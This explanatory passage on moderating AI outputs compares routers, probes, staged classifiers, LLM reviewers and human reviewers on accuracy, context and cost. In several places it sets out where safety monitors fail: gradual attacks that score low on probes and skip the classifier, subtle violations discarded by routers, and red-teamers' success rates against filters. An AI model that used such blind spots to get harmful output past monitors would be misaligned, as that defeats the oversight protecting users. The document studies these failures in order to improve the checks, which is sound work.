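Clustering can fail on the medicine leaflet. A leaflet with the right dose and one with the wrong dose may differ by a single digit, so their embeddings will be very close and clustering will probably put them together. The system then clears the dangerous leaflets if the representative has the right dose, or blocks the correct ones if the representative has the wrong dose and the reviewer notices. Clustering also hides errors that depend on context. Copies of "Your new front door looks lovely" are identical, and only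 the surrounding conversation shows which one is a threat.

Candidate selection can miss new kinds of harm. An image will not reach the language model if it resembles no known violation, comes from an account with a clean record and gets a low score from the older classifier. Feeding the results back into the next round helps find more of the harm the system already recognises, but does little to find other kinds.

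Copying a verdict also means that one mistake can affect many outputs. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 users nearly the same harmful answer, and the LLM reviewer has a 95% chance of catching it. If the reviewer judged each copy independently, it would miss about 50. If it judges one copy and applies the verdict to the rest, it has a 95% chance of missing none and a 5% chance of missing all 1,000. The average is 50 either way. In practice, a model that reads 1,000 nearly identical texts will tend to make the same mistake on all of them, so reviewing each copy adds less protection than the calculation suggests.

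### TikTok's later system

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for video, built by researchers at TikTok. A router, which is a model that needs little compute, compares each new video with a bank of examples chosen as high-risk. It passes only 2.5% of videos on to a language model that can also process video frames. The language model gives each of these a probability of breaking the rules, which lets the operator set a threshold.

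In a live test on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos on average, while precision improved by 19%. The researchers report that it used 1.5% of the compute needed to run the language model on every video. That figure is hard to reconcile with the compute formula, which gives at least 2.5% if 2.5% of videos reach the language model, unless those videos take less compute than average.

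A bigger problem is that the researchers drew all 50,000 test videos from those the router had passed on. On these videos, the language model did much better than an older classifier, with a best F1 of 0.61 against 0.37. But the test doesn't measure how many harmful videos were among the 97.5% that the router discarded. The researchers acknowledge a risk of missed detections but don't estimate it. They used a language model mainly to catch subtle violations, which are also the ones a similarity search is most likely to discard.

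### Filters on a model's own replies

A developer can first check its own model's replies with a linear probe, which takes less compute than any check a platform can run. As the model writes, it computes activations, the internal numbers it uses to choose each next token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to produce a score. Because the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A school or social network that receives only the finished text can't run such a probe.

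Cunningham and the other authors all work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has published unusually detailed figures on its filters' compute use and errors. The filters look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. They also raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000, or about 19 conversations. OpenAI's figure of up to 16% for safety reasoning is a share of total compute, which is equivalent to adding up to about 19% to everything else, so the two companies used similar proportions of extra compute.

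The 2026 paper compares four designs. Its compute figures set Anthropic's previous system at 100.

| Design | Relative compute | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for flagged exchanges | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for flagged exchanges | 3.5 | 0.050% |

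The design with a small and a larger classifier fits the compute formula. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the relative compute is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Part of the fall from 150 to 27.8 came from newer models, since updating the larger classifier alone cut compute by a factor of three. Replacing the small classifier was the obvious way to save more, because it used most of the compute. The probe that replaces it uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

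The probe also improves accuracy. For the exchanges it passes on, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's. The researchers found that a probe and a classifier agree less closely than two classifiers do, so each can correct some of the other's mistakes. Averaging the scores avoids part of the loss in the running example, where the LLM reviewer overrules the first filter. But an exchange that the probe scores too low never reaches the classifier.

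Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute and an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, to 0.05%. The 1% applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the same filter would add a larger percentage to the compute of a model that uses less. The 87% drop is relative to the 2025 rate of 0.38%, which came from about 19 conversations. When Anthropic measured both systems on live traffic, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

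Anthropic obtained the 0.05% by running the final filter alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. In the invented service, that rate would mean 50,000 refusals a day, almost exactly the number of false alarms left after the LLM reviewer. The filter's precision is unknown because the researchers don't report how many of the refused queries were dangerous. They do report that people hired to defeat the filters found 0.005 serious failures per thousand attempts in the final design, down from 0.019 in the previous one. The final figure rests on one failure in about 198,000 attempts, but it gives no sign that the final design, which uses less compute, misses more. These results cover only one narrow group of harms, and a filter for weapons wouldn't detect other problems, such as a wrong dose.

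Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a similar arrangement on prompts but not replies. They used the probe's verdict when its score was below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the prompts in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best setting increased the error rate, because Flash's verdict then replaced the probe's on prompts where the probe was more often right. They caution that the margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings.

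Their measure of error gave a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a percentage point of misses. When only one item in a thousand is bad, though, a percentage point of false alarms covers about 1,000 times as many items as a percentage point of misses, so one miss counts about as much as 100 false alarms.

In the same study, the low-compute check was weakest on conversations where the harmful purpose emerged gradually. The probe the team selected missed 26% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. On short attack prompts, each missed 8.6%. If the probe gives a gradual attack a low enough score, the system relies on that score alone and doesn't send the conversation to Flash.

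### What more compute cannot guarantee

No budget guarantees that a filter will catch every harmful output. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can produce harmful outputs that no efficient external filter can tell from harmless ones. The proof concerns specially constructed models and doesn't measure how often filters fail on deployed ones.

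In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) ran filters with increasing budgets on existing models and found that the rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harm largely by keywords, so some of the remaining output they counted as harmful may be harmless text that contains an alarming word.

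## Giving the reviewer enough context

Even an excellent reviewer will pass a medicine leaflet with the wrong dose if it cannot determine the correct one. Extra information can help the reviewer tell subtle errors from acceptable outputs, which lowering the flagging threshold cannot do. But it uses more tokens and time and reduces privacy, and in several experiments reviewers ignored it or used it badly.

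### Five kinds of missing context

A reviewer may not see the earlier conversation or other outputs. They may also not know who is speaking to whom, or may lack a fact from outside the text or a rule that covers the case. The examples in the table are invented.

| What is missing | Example | What would settle it | When no reviewer can settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrounding conversation | "Your new front door looks lovely", sent to someone who moved house to escape the sender | The earlier messages | The user never mentioned the move |
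| Who is speaking, and to whom | A slur that members of a group use among themselves | Information about the speaker and the audience | The account is anonymous |
| Facts outside the text | A wrong dose, or a legal brief that cites a court case nobody ever heard | A drug reference or a database of cases | Nobody has yet established the right answer |
| Other outputs | One of 500 differently worded five-star reviews of the same restaurant | The other 499 reviews | The other reviews are on sites the reviewer can't search |
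| A rule that covers the case | A weight-loss plan for a teenage wrestler, under a policy that bans "promoting eating disorders" | A decision by whoever writes the policy | Nobody has made that decision |

Most tests of automated reviewers leave out nearly all of this context. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models judge each Bluesky post alone. It says future tests should add conversation threads for identifying bullying, outside sources for fact-checking, and activity across the whole platform for detecting spam.

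If the context a reviewer needs is available, the operator has to decide whether providing it is worth the cost. If it isn't, even a more expensive reviewer can only guess, and the operator has to choose a default, such as treating every unverified user as a member of the public. A chatbot can also request missing information from the user before it answers, such as a child's weight when the safe dose depends on it.

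Sometimes another company holds the context a reviewer needs. The AI developer has the prompt that produced a fake restaurant review, but not the reviews that other companies' models wrote. The review site has all 500 reviews but none of the prompts.

### How often the conversation changes the verdict

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often context changes people's judgment of a comment, a figure they believed nobody had published. They took 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. One group of paid annotators saw only the comment, while another also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. Three people in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The two groups' verdicts differed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine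 were judged toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't.

The 5.2% is large relative to the share of toxic comments in the sample. The group with context found 16 toxic comments and the group without it found 11, but only seven were the same. If the group with context was right, the group without it caught 44% of the toxic comments, and four of its 11 flags were wrong. The 44% is only a rough indication, because the counts are small and two groups of three people would disagree on some comments even with identical information.

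Context can also excuse a remark. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 comments from a public dataset that ten people had already judged without context, and had five people judge each one again alongside the preceding comment. The majority verdict changed for 5.3% of comments, almost the same as in the Wikipedia study. But the share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments and rose for only 10%. It rose for "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", for example, from 37% without context to 80% when annotators saw the taunt it answered.

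Neither team found that adding the preceding comment improved a classifier's average score. When Xenos and colleagues gave the preceding comment to Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, the classifier's error fell only on comments where context had changed people's judgments by at least 20 percentage points. Such comments are rare, so the improvement doesn't show up in the average, just as high overall recall can hide poor recall on subtle errors.

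Both studies used public comments, many of which make sense alone. A chatbot's reply always answers a prompt, and without that prompt a reviewer can't tell whether "Yes, that mixture should work" is about a recipe or an explosive. Verdicts on chatbot replies therefore probably depend on context more often than verdicts on comments do. This fits Anthropic's finding that reading each reply together with its prompt roughly halved refusals of live queries.

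### Who is speaking, and to whom

Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that annotators who lack information about the speaker can bias a classifier trained on their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports their finding that widely used hate-speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets in that dialect offensive. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to label the same text offensive, so part of the problem was missing context.

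The pattern persists in at least one widely used classifier, toxic-bert. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as Standard American English. For "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8. These figures come from a single independent researcher, and they may not apply to newer systems because toxic-bert is an older kind of model than an LLM reviewer. Ghimire argues that the threshold does more harm than the scores, because applying the same threshold to everyone turns a difference in scores into a difference in removals.

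The relationship between speaker and listener matters too, because a remark that is harmless from a friend can be improper from a therapist. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three moderation systems on conversations between therapists and clients. Llama Guard caught 34% of the harmful items (its recall), OpenAI's Omni Moderation 9% and ShieldGemma 3%. Their balanced accuracy, which averages recall with the share of acceptable items passed, was between 0.51 and 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50. A model that the researchers trained for the task had a recall of 51% and a balanced accuracy of only 0.58. The roles may not fully explain these results, because harmful remarks in therapy can also be quiet in tone.

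### Quotation and purpose

Sometimes the item itself contains the necessary context, but the filter fails to use it. HateCheck, a test suite from 2021, tests for this with short sentences that each target one ability, such as distinguishing hate speech from a sentence that condemns it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which tested four recent models on the suite, counts 3,728 cases. Eighty-one of the underlying templates concern reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves.

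*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the error rates of three open models on HateCheck, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. On sentences that quote hate speech in order to condemn it, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. When the sentence referred to the hate without quoting it, the error rates fell to 80%, 69% and 42%. On reclaimed slurs, Llama-3 was wrong 71% of the time and Flan-T5 48%. All of these sentences are acceptable, so every error is a false alarm. An operator who used such a model to filter a chatbot's answers would block many that explain why a slogan is racist, because a good explanation often has to quote the slogan.

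These three models are small and no longer new, but stronger ones also have trouble judging why someone shared an item. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks the published rules of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok into 93 conditions. Experts decided which of these conditions each of 2,166 image-text pairs met. Some conditions concern what the item shows, such as sexual violence, while others concern why somebody shared it, such as to raise awareness.

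| Model | F1 on what the item shows | F1 on why somebody shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61 | 55 |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 84 | 36 |

LLaVAGuard, which was trained specifically for safety work, is the best of the four at detecting harmful content but by far the worst at identifying a legitimate reason for it.

### When the reviewer doesn't know what it lacks

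An LLM reviewer would be easier to use if it flagged the cases where it needed more information, because the operator could then supply context only for those. Lu and colleagues also tested whether models can do this. In 1,248 of their cases, the right decision depends on an audience or purpose that the case doesn't state. Models had to classify each case as decidable or not. On a scale where 100 is perfect and random guessing scores about 50, human experts scored 89. The best model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored 64.5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 59, GPT-5.4 scored 52 and Gemini 3.1 scored 39. Giving the models a structured list of the rules changed their scores by between −3.8 and +5.5 points.

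The researchers then supplied the missing information by giving models the same image and text with different stated audiences and purposes, such as a general audience or children. They counted a case as correct only if all the answers for it were right. The experts got 84% of cases right, and the best model got 35%. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that an operator can't rely on a reviewer to ask for context or to apply it consistently when given it. It is safer to decide in advance which kinds of output to always send with their history or a reference source.

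The same difficulty arises when the missing context is a rule. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides and Pallis, 2026) tested models that choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Giving them a dataset's own definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of their decisions, but did not consistently make them more accurate. Splitting the definition into several questions significantly improved results in only a fifth of comparisons. *GMP* tested more than 20 language models and found that they struggled to follow a new rule if it contradicted the judgments they had learned in training. An operator who fills a gap in the policy therefore also has to test whether the reviewer follows the new text.

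Past decisions can help where a written rule is vague. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) used software to find the five most similar posts that moderators had already ruled on, and gave these to two models along with the written rules. One model, Jev, became better at choosing which rule a post broke. The other, Laya, often just flagged more or fewer posts, as if its threshold had been moved, without getting better at separating good posts from bad ones. Similarity is also a risky guide to facts, because the closest precedent for a leaflet with the wrong dose may be an approved leaflet with the right one.

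### Why more context can lower accuracy

Studies of hate-speech detection disagree about whether context helps. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) summarises several in which usernames, article titles or earlier comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. It also cites work in which generic context made no difference or reduced accuracy. It argues that irrelevant context adds noise, so the choice of context matters more than the amount.

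The same summary cites a 6-point gain in identifying the target of hate in Facebook comments about migrants when the model was shown earlier replies. A reply such as "they should all go back" doesn't name its target, which the previous comment supplies.

People can also have too much to read. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave annotators all the preceding comments in a discussion, the annotators tended to ignore them altogether. The team then cut the context to the title and one earlier comment. They also asked whether the earlier comment was more or less toxic, which annotators couldn't answer without reading it.

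*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected judgments on 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Members and non-members of the group discussed disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. For most posts, the researchers had GPT-4o write a comment before and a comment after, some hostile and some harmless. Every model they tested was less accurate on posts with this context. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 68% on the whole test set to 64%, and the OpenAI Moderation API's from 64% to 61%. The two sets contain different mixtures of posts, so the drop doesn't prove that context confused the models and may show only that posts in context are harder to judge. The accuracy of a small model the team trained on such examples barely fell, from 75.2% to 74.5%, so training can probably teach a model to handle context.

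Too much text can also make a reviewer miss harmful content. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences into texts of 600 to 6,000 tokens and asked three small open models to list the harmful ones. When the models judged each sentence separately, they caught most of the harmful ones but also raised many false alarms. On one dataset, Llama-3 had a recall of 98% and a precision of 28%. In long texts, all three models missed more as the text grew. They often estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well but failed to identify the right ones. In short texts, however, the surrounding sentences sometimes improved the balance between misses and false alarms.

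Llama-3 was best at finding harmful sentences at the beginning of the text and worst at finding them at the end. If the same holds for conversations, the usual order is bad, because the newest reply, which the operator has to judge, comes last. Ghorbanpour and Fraser assembled their texts from unrelated sentences, and the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a large model that reads a coherent conversation may behave differently.

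### The cost in tokens, time and privacy

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns of 400 tokens each. A reviewer that checks every turn alone reads 20 × 400 = 8,000 tokens. If it reads each turn together with everything before it, it reads 400 tokens the first time, 800 the second and 8,000 the last:

400 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 400 × 210 = 84,000

That is 10.5 times as many. For a conversation of n equal-length turns, the ratio is (n + 1) / 2, so at 100 turns it is 50.5.

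| What the reviewer reads at each turn | Tokens for 20 turns | Compared with the turn alone |
|---|---|---|
| The turn alone | 8,000 | 1 |
| The turn and a 300-token summary of what came before | About 14,000, plus the cost of writing the summary | 1.75 |
| The turn and the three before it | 29,600 | 3.7 |
| Everything so far | 84,000 | 10.5 |
| Everything so far, with earlier turns at a tenth of the price | Same cost as 15,600 | 1.95 |

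The last row applies OpenAI's discount for recently processed text, known as caching. Such discounts generally require the new request to begin with exactly the same text as the old one. An operator who moves the newest turn to the front to help the model judge it will probably lose the discount.

The policy and the verdict reduce the ratio of the cost with history to the cost without it, because the reviewer has to read the policy and write the verdict at every turn in both cases. With a policy of 1,100 tokens and a verdict of 200, checking 20 turns with GPT-6 Astra costs 50 cents without history and $1.26 with it, before any discount. With GPT-6 Luna, it costs half a cent without history and 1.3 cents with it. The added cost of full context is therefore modest for a service that uses the cheaper model.

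The cheaper arrangements in the table either give the reviewer less context or run the check later. In the front-door example, a reviewer that reads only the previous three turns will miss the house move, and a summary may omit it as a minor detail. A single check at the end of the conversation would cover everything in just 8,000 tokens, but the user would already have received the harmful reply.

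Another way to save is to predict which comments need context, as Xenos and colleagues proposed. They trained a model to estimate this from the comment alone. Given one comment whose verdict depends on context and one whose verdict doesn't, it ranks the first higher about 80% of the time. If an operator supplied the full history for only a fifth of turns, spread evenly through the conversation, the reviewer would read about 23,000 tokens instead of 84,000. The approach works for comments that visibly refer to something else, such as a bare "NO!!", but nothing in the sentence about the front door suggests that it needs context.

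Giving the reviewer more context also adds delay, because it has to process a longer input before it can give a verdict. Looking up facts takes longer still. If a reply cites ten court cases and each search takes two seconds, checking them one after another adds 20 seconds, far more than most chatbot users would accept. The operator can run the searches at the same time, check only the riskiest claims, or deliver the reply first and correct it later. Correcting it later is a poor option if the reply gives a wrong dose, because the user may already have acted on it.

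Giving reviewers more context also exposes private information about people who have done nothing wrong. To judge one message out of 20, the reviewer reads the other 19, which may contain an address, a diagnosis or somebody else's secrets. This is more intrusive if the reviewer is a person or works for another company. Full history is therefore easier to justify for threats and weapons than for rudeness. Some context would also require the service to guess things users never disclosed. Telling reviewers the likely dialect of a tweet reduced one bias in Sap's study, but a service that did this routinely would in effect be inferring its users' race from their spelling.

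### Judging the advertiser instead of the ad

Google tried supplying context in a way that spreads the cost over many items. In *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) explain that Google's classifiers judged one ad at a time, without knowing the advertiser's brand or its other ads, and wrongly flagged too many as unsuitable for families. A human reviewer would have recognised what the company sold, but Google had too many advertisers for people to review them all.

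Running a language model on every advertiser would have cost too much, so the team first selected the advertisers whose ads the classifiers seemed most likely to have flagged by mistake. A single advertiser can have thousands of ads, so the system kept only the ads most relevant to the policy, ads that already had labels, and known false alarms. It combined these with information about the advertiser's website, its targeting and, where available, its entry in Google's database of facts about companies and people. It then removed duplicates to produce a profile of the advertiser.

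The language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, received the profile and the policy, with examples of what the policy does and doesn't cover. It had to summarise the advertiser, describe its products and then decide whether the advertiser was breaking the policy. It could also use whatever it had learned about the brand in training. The team labelled several hundred advertisers by hand and revised the instructions twice after sorting the model's mistakes by type.

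On a small final test, the model was 95% accurate. It recognised 95% of the good advertisers, and 97% of those it cleared were good. If all three figures come from the same sample, about 63% of the advertisers in it were good and the model cleared about one in 20 of the bad ones. These estimates are rough because the figures are rounded, and the model could clear a different share of bad advertisers in regular use.

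One profile can inform decisions about many ads. If a profile takes 5,000 tokens and the advertiser has 1,000 ads, the profile adds an average of five tokens per ad when they are reviewed together. Attaching it to every ad and judging each one separately would add 5,000 tokens per ad. A profile can also reveal harm that is visible only across many ads. Wallace and colleagues report that bad advertisers submit many similar ads, hoping a few will pass. If a filter catches 95% of such ads and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. A reviewer that sees all 20 together can recognise the tactic.

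A reputable advertiser can still run a bad ad, for example after somebody hijacks its account. A model that uses prior information about brands may also approve ads from famous companies more readily than ads from unknown ones.

A chatbot developer could build a similar profile of an account from its past conversations. A profile showing months of ordinary work on network security would make a question about password attacks less suspicious. But profiling would also give attackers a reason to behave well for a few months first, and the developer would be storing material far more private than a company's advertisements.

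### Meta's language claim and the evidence on accuracy

A reviewer also needs to understand the language and its local slang. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026, updated 19 March) claims that the company's newer systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously. It also claims that these systems account for more context, including regional code words and emoji meanings.

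The two coverage figures use different units, so they don't show how many languages Meta added or how well the systems work in each one. Meta reports results by type of violation, but not by language. For adult sexual solicitation, for instance, its systems found more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The company promises to switch to a new system only after it has consistently outperformed the existing one, but this test is easy to pass in a language that the old system didn't cover.

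Accuracy could vary widely without changing the coverage figure. For example, a system that caught 95% of bad outputs in English and 37% in Tagalog would still count as covering both languages.

Independent researchers have not published enough to settle how large such gaps are. *CREST* (2025) observes that most multilingual safety filters still favour a fairly small set of well-resourced languages (those with plenty of digital text to learn from), and gives the example of PolyGuard, which covers 17. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers on language models that judge text. In only eight of them were at least half the languages less-resourced, and six of those eight concentrated on South Asia. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which collected 1.07 million scores from such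 models, concludes that developers must validate both the model and its instructions separately for each language.

*SEAHateCheck* (2026) adapts HateCheck's approach to languages of Southeast Asia. In one set of results, OpenAI's o3 recognised 97% of direct threats and 88% of implicit insults against a group, while a DeepSeek model recognised 71% and 38%. Both models can process the language, but the DeepSeek model misses far more hate, especially when it is implicit. These tests contain only hateful sentences, so they don't measure false alarms, and a model that called everything hateful would score 100%.

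Poor tests can also show a gap that isn't there. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, examined a standard mathematics benchmark on which models did consistently worse in some languages than in others. Most of the difference disappeared after they corrected errors in the translated questions and standardised how they extracted the models' answers. Moderation tests can also hide a real gap, since a translated English insult may be easier to recognise than the slang people use. To find out how its filter performs in Tagalog, a developer therefore needs examples that Tagalog speakers wrote and labelled, including harmless ones.

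## Choosing between language models and people as reviewers

After deciding what context to supply, an operator has to choose whether a language model or a person will read it. Zefr, which Techopedia describes as a brand-protection firm, compared the two in 2025.

### Zefr's test of six models

In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, 500 for each of three categories that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Zefr's professional reviewers watched up to the first minute of each video and judged that 823 of the 1,500 belonged in the category they were collected for. Six models received the same footage, as video or still frames, with the accompanying text and a transcript. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether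 the video featured alcohol, and a single yes generally put the video in the category.

The study ranks reviewers by F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.85 has an F1 score of 0.88. The score is 1 only if both precision and recall are 1, and when they differ it is closer to the lower one.

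| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on death, injury and conflict | Cost of 1,500 videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zefr's reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.95 | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.92 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.72 | $25 |
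| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.64 | $419 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 | $459 |

Human reviewers had the best F1 score, although Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the risky videos. The figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 23% of the acceptable videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. One yes was enough to flag a video, which probably contributed to the false alarms because every extra question was another chance to flag an acceptable video. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama both flagged a lawn care company's video because its title was "grass dealer".

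GPT-4o had the opposite weakness. It missed 36% of the videos showing death, injury or conflict, compared with 4% for people and 5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For these videos, picking a good model mattered far more than deciding between the best model and a person.

Human review costs nearly 40 times as much as AI review, according to Techopedia's summary. That ratio holds for GPT-4o-mini, which had an F1 score of 0.88. Human review cost about 35 and 17 times as much as the two models that scored 0.91, and only 2.3 times as much as GPT-4o.

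The test also favoured the human reviewers. Zefr's own staff set the reference labels, and the models were scored on how well they matched those labels. The human score came from a senior colleague who checked a sample of the staff's work using the same house rules. If a reviewer mislabelled a video and nobody checked it, a model that judged it correctly was marked wrong. In one case that was checked, a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter, all six models were right and the reviewer was wrong.

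Levi and colleagues all work at Zefr, which sells this kind of classification and has an interest in their conclusion that combining people and models could cut costs. The models are also old, and OpenAI and Google have each replaced theirs several times since.

### Newer models and harder samples

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison from Pinterest. The company uses language models to label a daily sample of what its users see. Policy specialists prepared the reference answers, so the ordinary reviewers weren't scored against their own labels. The models' accuracy came within about 3.2% of the reviewers', and their F1 within about 0.5%. The models cost roughly 95% less per 1,000 labels.

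These are Pinterest's own figures, and the company keeps the underlying violation rates confidential. It also uses the labels only to estimate how common bad content is, never to remove anything. Misses and false alarms partly cancel out in an estimate, but if the labels were used for removal, every false alarm would take down a user's harmless post.

A model's score can depend heavily on which posts it is tested on. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave newer models Bluesky's policy and compared their verdicts on Bluesky posts with labels by the study's coauthors. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 both had an F1 of 0.92. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5's F1 was 0.60 and GPT-5.6's was 0.41. The coauthors judged 84% of the first set bad but only 2.7% of the second, and Gemini's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.55. Its recall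 also fell, from 0.97 to 0.67, though with only 27 bad posts in the random set, each miss lowers recall by almost four points.

About 55% of the videos in Zefr's test were positive, which makes the test easier than ordinary traffic, where bad items are rare. A model that scored an F1 of 0.91 on those videos could do much worse on ordinary traffic, and people's scores would fall too.

Both models outscored Bluesky's own moderation, which combines software and human moderators and had an F1 of 0.22 on the random posts. Bluesky's system flagged no acceptable posts in that sample but found only 12% of the bad ones. The models' higher scores don't show that they judge better than people, because the models read all 1,000 posts and Bluesky's moderators had probably never seen most of them.

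*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the newer tests. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, with three people judging each one. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only at very low precision, and automated detection was particularly poor in non-European languages. But the annotators themselves agreed only moderately on what counts as hate speech, so some of the model's measured errors are tweets that three other people might have labelled differently.

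The result also depends on who the human reviewers are. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gilardi and colleagues that ChatGPT was more accurate than crowd workers at about a thirtieth of the cost. Crowd workers do small online tasks for small payments and usually have little training in any one policy. Zefr's professionals, by contrast, outscored six later models. Neither result is much of a guide to checking a medicine leaflet for a wrong dose, where the relevant human reviewer is a pharmacist.

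### The price of one review

Reviewing a video costs 65 cents with a person and about 2 cents with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, according to Zefr's figures. Most AI output is text, which people can judge faster than video. The table below prices human review at $20 an hour, the wage that Tonneau and colleagues assume before adjusting for purchasing power, and uses the earlier estimates for OpenAI's models. The last column gives the daily cost of reviewing the 1,094,000 outputs that the invented service's first filter flags each day.

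| Reviewer | Cost per item | Daily cost for all flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.025 cents | $270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 cents | $27,000 |
| A person, ten seconds | 5.6 cents | $61,000 |
| A person, one minute | 33 cents | $365,000 |
| A person, five minutes | $1.67 | $1.8 million |

For a quick glance at an item, a person costs only about twice as much as GPT-6 Astra, but more than 200 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. The gap widens when the item requires thought, a search or more context. A conversation of 8,000 tokens is about 6,000 words, which takes a person about 25 minutes to read and costs over $8 in wages. GPT-6 Astra can read it for 8 cents. Finding subtle errors often requires reading a long history, so they are the most expensive errors to have people check for.

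Whether a human reviewer is worth the extra money depends on which mistakes the reviewer prevents. In Zefr's test, choosing a person over Gemini 2.0 Flash mainly avoided false alarms. If 8.7% of the items in a queue are bad, the same share as among the items the first filter flagged, avoiding each false alarm would cost about $3.30 at Zefr's prices. That is a lot to spend when a false alarm would block one chatbot reply, but very little when it would close a business's account.

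Human review can be affordable despite a high price per item if people see only a selection. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which software ranked tweets and people reviewed those at the top. Reducing users' exposure to hate in English by 80% would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. For all eight languages in the study, the cost was 7.9%. The maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is 10% of revenue. The team measured exposure by likes, replies and similar engagement in a tweet's first minutes, so these are rough estimates, but they suggest that platforms could afford far more human review than they buy.

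### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

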